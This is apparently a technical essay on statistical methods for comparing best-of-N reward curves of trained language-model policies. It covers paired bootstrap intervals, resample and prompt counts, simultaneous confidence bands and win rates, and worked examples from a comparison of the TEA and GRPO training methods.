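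Resampling only the answers, with the prompts fixed, has the opposite problem. It leaves out the first term, so it measures how much the result would change if the same prompts were run again, which is sometimes useful to know. *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each trained model three times on test sets of 50, 89 and 185 tasks and plots one standard deviation across the three runs. These error bars show how repeatable a score is on those tasks, but not whether a gain would hold up on other tasks. The paper reports paired confidence intervals separately for that purpose.

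### Pairing, on five prompts

Prompts differ enormously in how high their answers score, and two policies trained from the same model tend to score high on the same ones. Taking the gap prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. The identity behind this is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is large and positive when the policies find the same prompts easy. Here is a small example with invented best-of-N values.

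| Prompt | Policy A | Policy B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **6.0** | **7.2** | **1.2** |

The values range from −4 to 16, but B leads by 1 or 2 on every prompt. The sample variances are 53.5 for A and 55.7 for B, and the covariance is 54.5. The variance of the gap is therefore 53.5 + 55.7 − 2(54.5) = 0.2, and the standard error of the mean gap over five prompts is √(0.2/5) = 0.2. Ignoring the pairing drops the covariance term and gives a standard error of √(109.2/5), or about 4.7. The mean gap of 1.2 is six standard errors with pairing and about a quarter of one without it.

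An unpaired bootstrap draws one set of prompts for A and another for B. One resample might then compare A on prompt 5 with B on prompt 3, a difference of −18 that has nothing to do with the policies. This bug is easy to introduce by calling the random number generator twice instead of once.

Real policies are less neatly aligned than these. If two policies' values have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − ρ. In Miller's example the correlation is 0.5, so by his formula pairing halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12, though he mistakenly reports a cut of one third. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Wang (2025) showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

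Pairing cancels only the variation across prompts that the two policies share. Each policy's answers come from separate random draws, so their sampling errors are independent and both add noise to the estimated gap. With few answers per prompt, this noise also lowers the correlation between the two policies' per-prompt estimates, so pairing helps less.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

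Many plots show a separate interval around each curve, and readers check whether the two overlap. In the example, the usual t-based intervals run from about −3 to 15 for A and from about −2 to 16 for B. They overlap almost completely, although B scored higher than A on all five prompts. Each interval is wide because prompts differ, and that variation cancels when we subtract A's score from B's on each prompt.

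The overlap test would be too strict even if the policies had been tested on unrelated prompts. With 95% intervals, it requires the gap between the two estimates to exceed 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. For independent estimates, the correct threshold is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. When the standard errors are equal, the overlap test requires a gap 41% larger than necessary, which lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%.

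Intervals that don't touch are still good evidence of a difference. The standard error of a gap is at most the sum of the two separate standard errors, whatever the correlation, so if symmetric intervals don't touch, the paired interval for the gap will also exclude zero. If they do touch, the evaluator can't tell from the plot whether there is a difference and needs the interval for the gap itself.

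### Offsets and scales in the reward score

Reward models give a further reason to pair. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers usually use to fit them to human comparisons, depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}.$$

Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. The comparisons therefore leave a prompt-dependent offset undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write this as replacing R(x, y) with R(x, y) + c(x), and point out that best-of-N selection picks the same answers under both versions.

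The same argument applies to best-of-N values. Adding c(x) to every score on a prompt raises the maximum by c(x), so both policies' values rise equally and the gap between them stays the same. Suppose the reward model had added 100 points to every score on prompt 3. A would have 96 there and B would have 97. The paired standard error would still be 0.2, but the unpaired one would rise from 4.7 to about 25, even though neither policy had changed.

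The offset, meaning the overall level of a prompt's scores, carries some information about how good the prompt's answers are. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward scores to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. When they first subtracted each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference answers, the chosen answers were rated less helpful for all six reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When two policies are compared on the same prompts, the offset cancels whether or not it is informative.

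Pairing does not remove differences of scale between prompts. If the reward model stretches the scores on one prompt by a factor of five, the gap on that prompt also grows by a factor of five. In the example, stretching the scores on prompt 2 this way would raise its gap from 2 to 10, although each policy would still return the same answers. The average gap would become 2.8, with a standard error of 1.8, and prompt 2 would account for 71% of the total.

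Unlike the offset, the scale of the rewards does affect Bradley–Terry training. Doubling a one-point gap raises the higher-scoring answer's predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%. But the scale learned from comparisons reflects how predictable labelers' choices are, which differs by kind of prompt. Labelers may agree almost perfectly about which of two sums is correct and split evenly over two poems, in which case the average gap will depend more on arithmetic prompts than on poetry prompts. Pairing can't correct this, but the share of prompts that each policy wins stays the same when a prompt's rewards are multiplied by a positive number, which is one reason to report it next to the average gap.

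### Percentile, t, BCa and bootstrap-t

The *percentile interval* runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled averages. It is the simplest bootstrap interval, but it is too narrow when there are few prompts.

The five prompts show why. Each resampled average equals 1 plus a fifth of the number of times that prompt 2 comes up in the draw. The percentile interval runs from 1.0 to 1.6, and it could never extend below 1.0 because no observed gap is smaller than 1. The *paired t interval* takes the average gap plus or minus a multiple of its standard error,

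$$\bar d\pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where s is the sample standard deviation of the gaps and $t_{n-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With five prompts the multiple is 2.78, and the interval runs from 0.64 to 1.76, nearly twice as wide.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives two reasons why the percentile interval is too narrow. The standard deviation of the resampled averages is too small by a factor of √((n−1)/n), and the interval, unlike a t interval, isn't widened to account for error in the estimated spread. Hesterberg calculates the combined effect for normally distributed data. The coverage column below is calculated from his miss rates, and the row for 250 prompts extends his formula to that sample size.

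| Prompts | Misses on each side (target 2.5%) | Coverage (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 94.0% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 94.4% |
| 250 | 2.6% | 94.8% |

At 250 prompts, the problem nearly disappears for normal data. Skewed gaps are a separate problem, which can arise when one policy gains a lot on a few prompts and little on the rest. The sample may then contain too few of the extreme prompts, so a correct interval has to extend further toward the long tail. The t interval is symmetric, so it doesn't adjust for this. The percentile interval does, but according to Hesterberg it has only about a third of the asymmetry it needs. The t interval is still more accurate for up to 34 observations from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, because the percentile interval's narrowness matters more in small samples.

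Two refinements address skew. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval adjusts which percentiles of the bootstrap averages it uses to correct for bias and skewness, but it doesn't correct for narrowness. The bootstrap-t computes a t statistic for each resample, which is the resampled average minus the original average, divided by the resample's own standard error. It then uses the percentiles of those statistics in place of the standard t multiple. Its one-sided errors shrink like 1/n as the number of prompts n grows, compared with 1/√n for the percentile and ordinary t intervals.

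The bootstrap-t's better rate does not guarantee that it works well in a tiny sample. In the five-prompt example, about a third of resamples omit prompt 2. All the gaps in those resamples equal 1, so the standard error is zero and the bootstrap-t would have to divide by zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, are more pessimistic about small test sets. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors". They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. In simulations of paired comparisons, both types of interval did badly with few questions. Bowyer and colleagues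 recommend Bayesian intervals instead.

Their scores were all 0 or 1, though, which causes much of the trouble. When a model answers every question correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. This rarely happens with gaps between reward scores. The paper's Bayesian models are for right-or-wrong outcomes, so using them for reward gaps would require a new model of how the gaps vary. The warning does apply directly to curves where the reward is a pass-or-fail check.

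For continuous rewards and a few hundred prompts, the choice of interval matters little. Hesterberg advises computing both the percentile and t intervals and checking whether they agree, which takes little extra work. Li and colleagues' main interval at bo128 extends 0.26 below the estimate and 0.25 above it, so there is hardly any skew for a more complex method to correct. With fewer than about 40 prompts, the t interval is the safer default. An evaluator who prefers the bootstrap can widen the percentile interval as Hesterberg proposes, which with ten prompts means using roughly the 0.9th and 99.1st percentiles.

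### How many resamples?

The bootstrap adds its own random error, because two runs on the same data draw different prompts. Li and colleagues report the bo128 interval for TEA minus GRPO as [1.305, 1.819] in their main results and as [1.307, 1.828] in two later tables. The underlying bo128 values are identical to three decimals, so the difference appears to come from running the bootstrap twice on the same set of gaps.

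Differences of this size are normal for 1,000 resamples. The share of resampled averages that fall below the true 2.5% point has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.025\times0.975/1000}\approx0.005,$$

so a nominal 2.5th percentile could easily be the 1.5th or the 3.5th. In reward points, each end of the bo128 interval has a simulation error of about 0.011, and the two printed versions differ by 0.002 at one end and 0.009 at the other.

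An error of 0.01 doesn't matter for a gap of 1.57, but it can matter when a result is borderline. Li and colleagues trained and evaluated with a different reward model in one robustness check, and the gap at bo256 was 0.209, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.405. The simulation error at the lower end is about 0.009, so a different random seed might well have produced an interval that excludes zero.

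Efron suggested in 1993 that 1,000 resamples were enough for confidence intervals. Hesterberg argues for more, because computers are now faster and two people with the same data should get the same answer. He calculates that about 15,000 resamples give a 95% chance of keeping the tail probability between 2.25% and 2.75%, and suggests 10,000 for routine use. For the bo128 gap, 15,000 would reduce the simulation error at each end of the interval to 0.003. Extra resamples make the ends more stable but don't narrow the interval, because they add no information about the policies.

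### How many prompts?

The interval's width depends on the spread of the per-prompt gaps and the number of prompts. The main bo128 interval is 0.514 points wide, which gives a standard error of 0.131 and a spread of, again, about 2.1 points. This spread is larger than the average gap, so TEA trails GRPO on a fair number of prompts.

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the interval takes four times as many. Li and colleagues would need 1,000 prompts to go from about ±0.26 to ±0.13. Their held-out pool contains 2,000, so the obstacle is the work of generating and scoring answers.

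To plan a new evaluation, it helps to ask how small a gap it could reliably detect. Miller's formula for the number of prompts is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where s is the spread of the gaps and Δ is the true gap to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With s = 2.1 and 250 prompts, the smallest such gap is about 0.37 points. TEA's lead over GRPO is four times that. The best competing method trained for best-of-N led GRPO by only 0.26 at bo256, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.58, and confirming a lead that small would take about 750 prompts.

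Miller applies the formula to accuracy scores and finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. His calculation uses the variance of 1/9 from the pairing example, but the correct variance is 1/12, which gives 727 questions.

Spreading a fixed total number of answers over more prompts is nearly always better than sampling more answers per prompt. Using the rough figures for bo128, doubling the answers per prompt from 512 to 1,024 would cut the variance by about 15%, while doubling the prompts would cut it by 50% with the same total number of answers. However, each prompt needs at least N answers for an unbiased estimate.

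Li and colleagues doubled the number of prompts for a few of their methods. On a set of 500 that includes the original 250, TEA's lead at bo128 was 1.34. If the shared prompts kept their scores, the other 250 must have averaged about 1.12, which is below the whole of the original interval. A second sample of the same size has its own error, so its average lands outside the first sample's 95% interval about one time in six by chance. But the two halves differ by 0.45 points, or about 2.4 standard errors of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 70 tries. TEA is clearly ahead at either value, but 1.34 is the better estimate of its lead.

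## How should a whole curve be reported across many values of N?

A paired interval covers one budget, but a best-of-N comparison usually has eight or nine budgets. A reader needs the items in this table to judge the whole curve. The examples in parentheses come from the main experiment by Li and colleagues.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Number, source and any overlap with training (250, no overlap) |
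| M | Answers per prompt (256) |
| Grid of N | All budgets, including unflattering ones (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256) |
| Estimator | Grouped or all-subsets (grouped, in consecutive blocks) |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-p and length limit for each policy |
| Policies | Training checkpoint and the rule for choosing it (highest average of the top 10 of 32 answers, on 128 validation prompts) |
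| Reward model | Exact version, and whether training used the same one (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for both) |
| Results | Each policy's curve, and the difference curve with paired intervals |
| Resampling | Number of resamples and type of interval (1,000, paired by prompt) |

Decoding settings are easy to leave out, but they can determine the result. Top-p restricts each token to the most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to p, so a low value makes repeated answers more alike. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) reran a published comparison between ordinary repeated sampling and GuidedSampling, in which one model first proposes ideas for solving a problem. The original comparison used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5 for repeated sampling. When they ran both methods with a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, GuidedSampling had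 the lower pass@50 for 24 of 25 pairs of models.

Publishing each prompt's best-of-N values also helps, because readers can then compute any of the intervals discussed below. For 250 prompts and nine budgets, the file is small.

### Why the difference curve matters most

Li and colleagues repeated their comparison of TEA and GRPO on HH-helpful, a set of prompts from Anthropic's dialogues with a helpful assistant. GRPO's curve rises from 2.04 at bo1 to 18.35 at bo256, and TEA's rises from 3.02 to 20.16. When both curves are plotted together, the gap between them is about a tenth of the plot's height. Subtracting one curve from the other removes the rise they share and leaves the difference, which the paired intervals describe.

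| N | TEA's lead | 95% interval | Width | Win/tie/loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 to 1.25 | 0.57 | 71.6 / 2.0 / 26.4 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.07 to 1.69 | 0.62 | 76.8 / 2.0 / 21.2 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.32 to 1.96 | 0.64 | 78.0 / 2.0 / 20.0 |
| 8 | 1.79 | 1.48 to 2.12 | 0.64 | 78.4 / 2.0 / 19.6 |
| 16 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 2.27 | 0.69 | 77.6 / 2.0 / 20.4 |
| 32 | 1.98 | 1.61 to 2.37 | 0.76 | 75.2 / 2.4 / 22.4 |
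| 64 | 1.94 | 1.50 to 2.36 | 0.85 | 72.8 / 2.0 / 25.2 |
| 128 | 1.82 | 1.34 to 2.27 | 0.93 | 67.2 / 2.4 / 30.4 |
| 256 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.32 | 1.05 | 64.8 / 3.6 / 31.6 |

The lead doubles between bo1 and bo32, then falls by 0.18 between bo32 and bo256. The intervals in the table can't be used to tell whether that drop is real, because the errors at the two points are correlated. To find out, an evaluator would have to subtract one lead from the other on each prompt and bootstrap the differences.

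### Nine points from one experiment

All nine intervals exclude zero, but they are not independent evidence, because every row uses the same 250 prompts and the same 256 answers per prompt from each policy. If those prompts happen to favor TEA, its measured lead is too large in every row.

*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) shows that extending a sample from k answers to ℓ changes the winner with probability at most 1 − k/ℓ, which limits how much results at neighboring values of N can differ. The best of 128 answers therefore has at least an even chance of still being the best after another 128 are drawn. A fresh set of prompts would be a much better second test than another point on the same curve.

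### Which claims need a simultaneous band?

The intervals in the table are pointwise, meaning that each is built to cover the true lead at its own N 95% of the time. A simultaneous band is wider and covers the true lead at every N on the grid at once 95% of the time.

If nine estimates were independent, their pointwise 95% intervals would all be correct only 63% of the time. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), a paper on experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time, reports similar coverage: pointwise 95% intervals at eight time points covered the whole curve only about 63–68% of the time. The points on a reward curve are more strongly correlated, so the shortfall should be smaller, but an evaluator has to estimate it from the data.

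Some claims about a curve need only pointwise intervals, not a band. If the evaluator named bo128 as the main result in advance, the pointwise interval at bo128 is the right one. Pointwise intervals are also enough for the claim that TEA leads at every N on the grid. If TEA doesn't lead at some N, an evaluator would make this claim by mistake only when the interval at that N falls entirely above zero, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. The HH-helpful results support a lead across the whole grid.

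A band is necessary when the evaluator picks an N after looking at the curve, or wants to state the size of the lead at all nine budgets at once. For example, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimate how much best-of-N selection improves a model's true quality at several budgets, then choose the N whose improvement has the highest lower bound. If no lower bound is above zero, they keep N = 1. They use simultaneous bounds because searching over many pointwise bounds would too often find a positive one by chance.

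### Building the band

Schweisthal and colleagues use a multiplier bootstrap, which gives each prompt a random weight instead of redrawing prompts. They apply it to doubly robust estimates, but it works equally well on the gaps between two policies. Here, $d_{i,N}$ is the gap on prompt $i$ at budget $N$.

1. For each N, compute the mean gap $\bar d_N$ and the standard deviation $s_N$ of the gaps across the n prompts.
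2. Draw one random number $\xi_i$ per prompt from a standard normal distribution, and use it for that prompt at every N.
3. For each N, compute the standardized deviation
$$Z_N=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,\frac{d_{i,N}-\bar d_N}{s_N}.$$
4. Record the largest $Z_N$ on the grid.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and let c be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
6. At every N, report the lower bound $\bar d_N-c\,s_N/\sqrt n$.

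Using the same $\xi_i$ at every N preserves the correlation between budgets. Separate draws for each N would treat the nine estimates as independent and make c too large. Standardizing accounts for the gaps varying more at some budgets than at others. Without it, the noisy bo256 estimate would often determine the maximum and make the bounds at small N looser than necessary.

These bounds are one-sided, so they show how small the lead might be but not how large. For a two-sided band, the evaluator records the largest absolute value of $Z_N$ in step 4 and reports $\bar d_N\pm c\,s_N/\sqrt n$.

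The paired prompt bootstrap can produce the same kind of band. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) uses a bootstrap to build such bands for weather and economic forecasts. An evaluator draws one set of prompts, uses it to compute the average gap at all nine budgets, subtracts the original averages, and divides each difference by the bootstrap standard deviation at that N. The largest absolute result replaces the maximum in step 4. In one of the paper's examples, a forecasting model scored better than its rival at every horizon, but the simultaneous band supported an improvement only up to the third quarter.

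The band from the maximum is at most 41% wider than the pointwise intervals. A two-sided pointwise interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, and a Bonferroni interval, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the nine values of N, extends 2.77. The band from the maximum lies between these two. On HH-helpful, even the Bonferroni band excludes zero at every N. Its lowest point is 0.57, at bo1, and at bo256 it runs from about 1.06 to 2.54.

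Bootstrap bands are approximate and become more accurate with more prompts. For accuracy curves, where every outcome is 0 or 1, Sarkar and Baichoo construct bands with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. For 100 questions and every N up to 64, they needed about 79,000 answers to get within about three percentage points, while an unbiased estimate of the same curve takes 6,400. Their bands also require outcomes to have fixed limits, which reward scores usually lack.

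A band also covers only the budgets on its grid. Since each policy's curve can only rise, its value at N = 96 lies between its values at 64 and 128. For accuracy curves, *The geometry of AI validation* (2026) bounds the difference in accuracy between budgets m and n by |ln(m/n)|/e, so a grid with equal steps in log N can cover every budget. But the bound is 25 percentage points when the budget doubles, so a claim about budgets between the plotted points may need a finer grid.

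### Why precision often falls at large N

The HH-helpful interval is 0.57 points wide at bo1 and 1.05 at bo256. Each prompt has fewer groups as N grows, from 128 at N = 2 to one at N = 256. The maximum of a large group varies less than a single score, but the number of groups falls much faster than the variance of the maximum. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, the typical error in one prompt's estimate grows from about 0.06σ at bo1 to 0.4σ at bo256.

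The interval widens more when this noise is large relative to the real differences between prompts. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, the interval grew only from 1.25 to 1.41 points across the grid. The gaps on that model differ so much from prompt to prompt that the extra noise hardly widens the interval. With a different reward model, the interval was narrowest at bo8 (0.21 points) and about twice as wide at bo256.

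M should therefore be well above the largest N, ideally at least four times as large. With the rough variance figures for the main experiment, an interval from one group of N answers per prompt is about 66% wider than with unlimited answers. With four groups it is 20% wider, and with eight groups 10%. Adding prompts would narrow the interval more efficiently, but the test set may not have any more. Adding answers also reduces a bias in the win rate that more prompts can't remove. An evaluator limited to M = 256 could end the headline result at bo64 and mark the points beyond it as less certain.

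### Win, tie and loss rates

The win/tie/loss rate gives the share of prompts on which one policy's estimated best-of-N value is above, equal to or below the other's. It helps show whether a policy improves on most prompts or gains a lot on a few, which the mean lead doesn't show. Li and colleagues count a tie when the two values differ by at most a billionth. On HH-helpful, 2% of prompts tie even at bo1, where each value is an average over 256 scores, so both policies almost certainly gave the same answers to those prompts.

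On HH-helpful, TEA's win rate falls from 78.4% at bo8 to 64.8% at bo256, while its mean lead barely changes, from 1.79 to 1.80. Noisier estimates of the per-prompt gaps can produce this pattern even if TEA helps on just as many prompts at large N. Suppose a policy truly leads by one point on every prompt. If the estimated gaps have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy will appear to win 98% of the prompts. If the standard deviation is 2, it will appear to win only 69%. Random errors tend to cancel across prompts in the mean, but they pull the win rate toward one half because they turn more wins into losses than losses into wins.

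The widths of the HH-helpful intervals imply that the per-prompt gaps have a standard deviation of 2.6 points at bo8 and 4.2 at bo256. If the gaps were normally distributed, these spreads would give win rates of 76% and 66%, close to the observed rates. The method used to separate noise from real differences in the main experiment suggests that noise makes up about 40% of the variance at bo256. Without that noise, the win rate at bo256 would be about 71%. By this rough estimate, noise explains around half of the fall in win rate from bo8 to bo256, and the rest comes from TEA's advantage varying more between prompts when N is large.

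Win rates should be reported with N, M (the number of answers per prompt), and their own confidence interval. With 250 prompts, a win rate of 65% has a standard error of three percentage points. Comparing win rates from evaluations with different values of M is risky because a larger M tends to produce a more lopsided result for the same two policies.

### Choosing the baseline or the budget afterwards

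Li and colleagues compare TEA with the strongest of several earlier methods that also train for best-of-N. They use the test results to pick this baseline separately at each N. The baseline is CAT-BoN at bo64, which weights answers by their rank in the training group, and BoN-max second at bo128 and bo256.

The winner at each N has usually had some luck, so its score is a little too high. This makes TEA's lead over the baseline look smaller, so a claim that TEA is better remains conservative, but it exaggerates the baseline's lead over GRPO. The effect is small here, since using CAT-BoN throughout would lower the baseline by 0.03 points at bo128 and 0.05 at bo256. A line through the winners would still be misleading, because no single policy produced that curve.

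It is better to choose the baseline on validation prompts or to plot every method. If an evaluator chooses the baseline on the test prompts, a single band that covers every baseline at every N can account for that choice. With five baselines and nine budgets, the Bonferroni band extends 3.26 standard errors each way, only 18% wider than the 2.77 for one baseline.

Picking the most flattering N is worse, because it biases the result toward the new method. If the true lead were equal at nine budgets and the errors were independent, the largest of the nine estimates would be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Correlation between budgets reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. In Li and colleagues' test with another reward model, TEA's estimated lead ranged from 0.20 at bo8 to 0.29 at bo64, which is almost 50% higher. The evaluator should name the main N before seeing the test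 results, preferably the N the deployed system will use.

### How large is a one-point lead?

Raw scores from different reward models are not on a common scale. In the robustness check with a different reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, TEA led by 0.25 points at bo128, compared with 1.57 in the main experiment. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller leads to the new model's scale, but scale probably explains only part of the difference. From bo1 to bo256, GRPO's curve rises by 8.1 points under the new model and 14.4 under the old one, so the scales seem to differ by a factor of about 1.8, while TEA's lead is smaller by a factor of about six.

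The gap between the curves can be measured horizontally, in numbers of answers, to avoid depending on the reward model's units. In the main experiment, interpolating on a logarithmic axis suggests that GRPO would need about 360 answers to match TEA's best-of-128 score, or 2.8 times as many. With the Qwen3-8B reward model, it would need about 176, or 1.4 times as many. Shifting or stretching all the scores leaves these ratios unchanged because both curves move together.

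Another remedy is to use ranks instead of raw scores. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* replaces each score with the probability that a new answer to the same prompt would score lower. This probability lies between 0 and 1, and shifting or stretching all the scores on a prompt doesn't change it. Using it also keeps a few prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the average.

To compare two policies, an evaluator has to rank both against answers from one common reference policy. The paper instead ranks a policy's answers against other answers from the same policy, which suits its purpose of deciding when to stop sampling but would be useless for comparing policies. If there are no ties, the best of N answers beats a fresh answer from the same policy with probability N/(N+1), so every policy would have the same curve. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami,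 Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that N/(N+1) is the upper limit when ties can occur.

Ranks still discard the size of a lead. An answer that barely beats every reference answer gets the same rank as one that beats them all by ten points. At large N, both policies' best answers may rank above nearly all of the reference answers, so both curves approach 1 and the gap between them shrinks. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* points out that when scores are already comparable across prompts, such as right or wrong, ranks measure relative performance on each prompt instead of mean accuracy. It is therefore better to show a rank-based curve alongside the raw curve than in place of it.

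### N, compute or divergence on the horizontal axis

N is the simplest horizontal axis, and it is fair when the two policies use about the same compute per answer. TEA's answers in the main experiment are about 3% shorter than GRPO's, so equal N means nearly equal compute.

The choice of axis matters more when the models differ in size. Li and colleagues trained GRPO policies with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and tested both on the same prompts with the same reward model. At bo32, the larger policy leads by 10.4 points. If compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, generating 32 answers from the larger model takes as much compute as generating 256 from the smaller one, and at equal generation compute the lead is only 6.9 points. But the reward model also has 8 billion parameters and reads every answer. With scoring included, 32 answers from the larger model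 take about as much compute as 57 from the smaller one, and the lead is roughly 9.3 points. An evaluator who uses a compute axis should therefore state which steps it includes. Labiad and colleagues give both of their methods 100 answers per problem, which leaves out the compute GuidedSampling uses to generate ideas.

Compute also differs from waiting time. A server can generate many answers in parallel, but the batch finishes only when its longest answer does, and heavy load on the server adds further delay. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* therefore accounts for both compute and delay by converting the delay into an equivalent number of answers and adding it to the number generated.

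The third option is the KL divergence from the starting model. OpenAI's summarization paper and many later ones treat the formula ln N − (N−1)/N as its exact value for best-of-N selection, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Selecting the better answer can never raise the divergence above ln 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 4.55 at N = 256 and grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that a sample of N is unlikely to contain duplicates. This is plausible for long answers, but not for short ones or for a policy that training has made repetitive.

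Even where it is accurate, the formula can't put two trained policies on one scale. It measures the distance from the policy that generated the answers, and each trained policy has already moved away from the starting model. At N = 128 it gives 3.86 for both, even if one drifted much further in training. Write π for the trained policy, $\pi^{(N)}$ for the distribution of its selected answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the starting model. The full divergence on a prompt is

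$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi\big)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{(N)}}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The formula bounds only the first term on the right. The second term is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the selected answers. It can differ from the drift measured on ordinary answers because selection favors some answers over others. An evaluator who can compute both models' probabilities can estimate this term from the existing pool by sorting the answers by reward and averaging their log-ratios with the all-subsets weights.

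## What can the shape of the curve show about training?

The Gaussian formula splits a best-of-N value into a mean and a spread, so the shape of a lead can show which of the two training changed. Policy B's lead over policy A is

$$V_N^B-V_N^A=(\mu_B-\mu_A)+c_N(\sigma_B-\sigma_A),$$

where the means and spreads are averages over prompts. A lead that is the same at every N points to a shift of the whole distribution. A lead that grows with N points to a wider spread, and one that shrinks points to a narrower spread. The experiments of Li and colleagues contain both a nearly pure shift and a large change in spread.

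### Training for the best of 128 with 64 samples

Li and colleagues designed TEA to address a mismatch between training, which has to cover tens of thousands of prompts, and deployment, where a system may generate hundreds of answers to one hard prompt.

Their baseline, GRPO, credits each answer in proportion to its distance from the group average, which aims training at the mean score, bo1.

TEA aims at the best-of-N value extrapolated from the top quarter of the scores. With 64 answers to a prompt, it takes the top 16 and records their lowest score r, their mean m and their standard deviation s. Apart from a constant factor, each of the 16 then gets the credit

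$$(u-r)+\frac{k}{2s}\Big[(u-m)^2-(r-m)^2\Big],$$

where u is the answer's score and k is the multiplier of s in the extrapolation formula, about 2.7 for a target of N = 128. The credit measures how much the extrapolated value would rise if the policy gave that answer slightly more often. Finally, TEA replaces negative credits with zero and subtracts the group's average credit from every answer.

The squared term makes TEA much more selective than "the top quarter" suggests. If the scores are Gaussian, only answers more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean end up with positive credit, which is about four of the 64. Before the final subtraction, an answer 2.5 standard deviations above the mean gets nearly three times the credit of one at 2.0, compared with 1.25 times under GRPO.

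Li and colleagues tested whether this rule updates the model in the right direction. They stored 512 answers to each prompt and used them to compute the update that would raise bo128 fastest, then measured its cosine similarity to each method's update, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With 64 answers per prompt, TEA scored 0.76 and GRPO 0.18. Five earlier methods that train for best-of-N scored between 0.14 and 0.60.

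TEA's estimate of the ideal update has a bias that shrinks in proportion to the number of training answers. The Prefix-TEA variant combines estimates from the first 40, 48, 56 and 64 answers so that the largest part of the bias cancels. In the main experiment, Prefix-TEA scored slightly below plain TEA at every N, so bias was probably not the main limit on TEA's scores.

The main experiment trains Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on about 35,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions for chat models. The same reward model scores the answers in training and in the final test. Every method gets 450 training steps and the same KL penalty, and the methods differ only in how they assign credit. (One extra baseline also gets twice as many answers per prompt.)

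TEA's lead over GRPO shrank only slightly, from 1.57 points at best-of-128 to 1.48 at best-of-256 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.77). An independent language-model judge also preferred TEA's selected answers more often than not.

### Shift or spread?

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with other prompts, another reward model and other policies. The last column below roughly estimates how much wider TEA's scores are spread than GRPO's. It is the change in TEA's lead between bo1 and bo256, divided by 2.83, the value of $c_N$ at N = 256.

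| Setting | TEA's lead at bo1 | TEA's lead at bo256 | Implied extra spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, main experiment | 1.71 | 1.48 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B reward model | 0.28 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HH-helpful prompts | 0.98 | 1.80 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 3.54 | 0.97 |

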